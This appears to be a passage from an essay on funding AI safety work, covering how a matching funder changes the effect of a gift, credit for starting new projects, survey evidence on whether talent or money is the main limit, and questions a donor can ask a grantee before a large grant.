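Sometimes a gift attracts other money instead of displacing it. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. For these groups, each dollar from another donor can lead Good Ventures to give about one more. In the example, A's $400,000 could then raise the group's income by about $800,000. But Good Ventures could have given its extra $400,000 to someone else, so A's effect on the whole field is smaller.

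*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls the creation of new projects "active grantmaking". Grantmakers who do this have a better claim to credit, because the organisations they help start probably would not exist without them. However, the founders would have been doing something else, and a fair review would subtract the value of that work.

### Whether people or money limits the field

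Displacement matters most when there is more money than good projects, because donors then compete to fund the same groups. Attendees who wrote memos for a private summit on existential risk in February 2026 broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people, not of money, was the main limit on AI safety.

The survey addressed that question only indirectly, by asking people to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14 areas. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. One respondent wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and less emphasis on juniors.

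These answers come from a selected group, because the organisers invited people already worried about existential risk. One critic guessed that the attendees represented only about 30% of the thinking on the subject. Leaders of funded organisations are also more likely to notice their own difficulty finding staff than other people's difficulty finding funding. Rejected applicants might well have given the opposite answer.

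Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmaking staff had held back its giving. He added that his team had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. If he was right, hiring more grantmakers would not help unless some of them also helped new projects to form. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* also questions whether anyone is ready to direct the wealth from Anthropic.

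Research on scientists in general somewhat supports the view that finding the right people matters. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a national survey of American researchers to estimate how productive those researchers believed they were. They found very large differences and calculated that allocating the existing budget better could be worth billions of dollars, with much of the gain coming from new ways to identify talented scientists. The estimate depends on researchers' beliefs about themselves and does not cover AI safety separately.

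A lack of money still limits small projects. In the July 2026 round on grantmaking.ai, nearly two-thirds of the proposals that reviewers endorsed received no funding, although people had already offered to do the work. Large organisations may be limited by hiring instead. Another $10 million is of little use to a group that cannot find anyone to lead a new team.

Before making a large grant, a donor can ask the group how long its last senior vacancy stayed open, how many good candidates it turned away for lack of money, and what it would do with another $1 million. A group that turned away five strong candidates needs money, but if a group has had the salary available for a year and found nobody, the donor could do more by helping it recruit.
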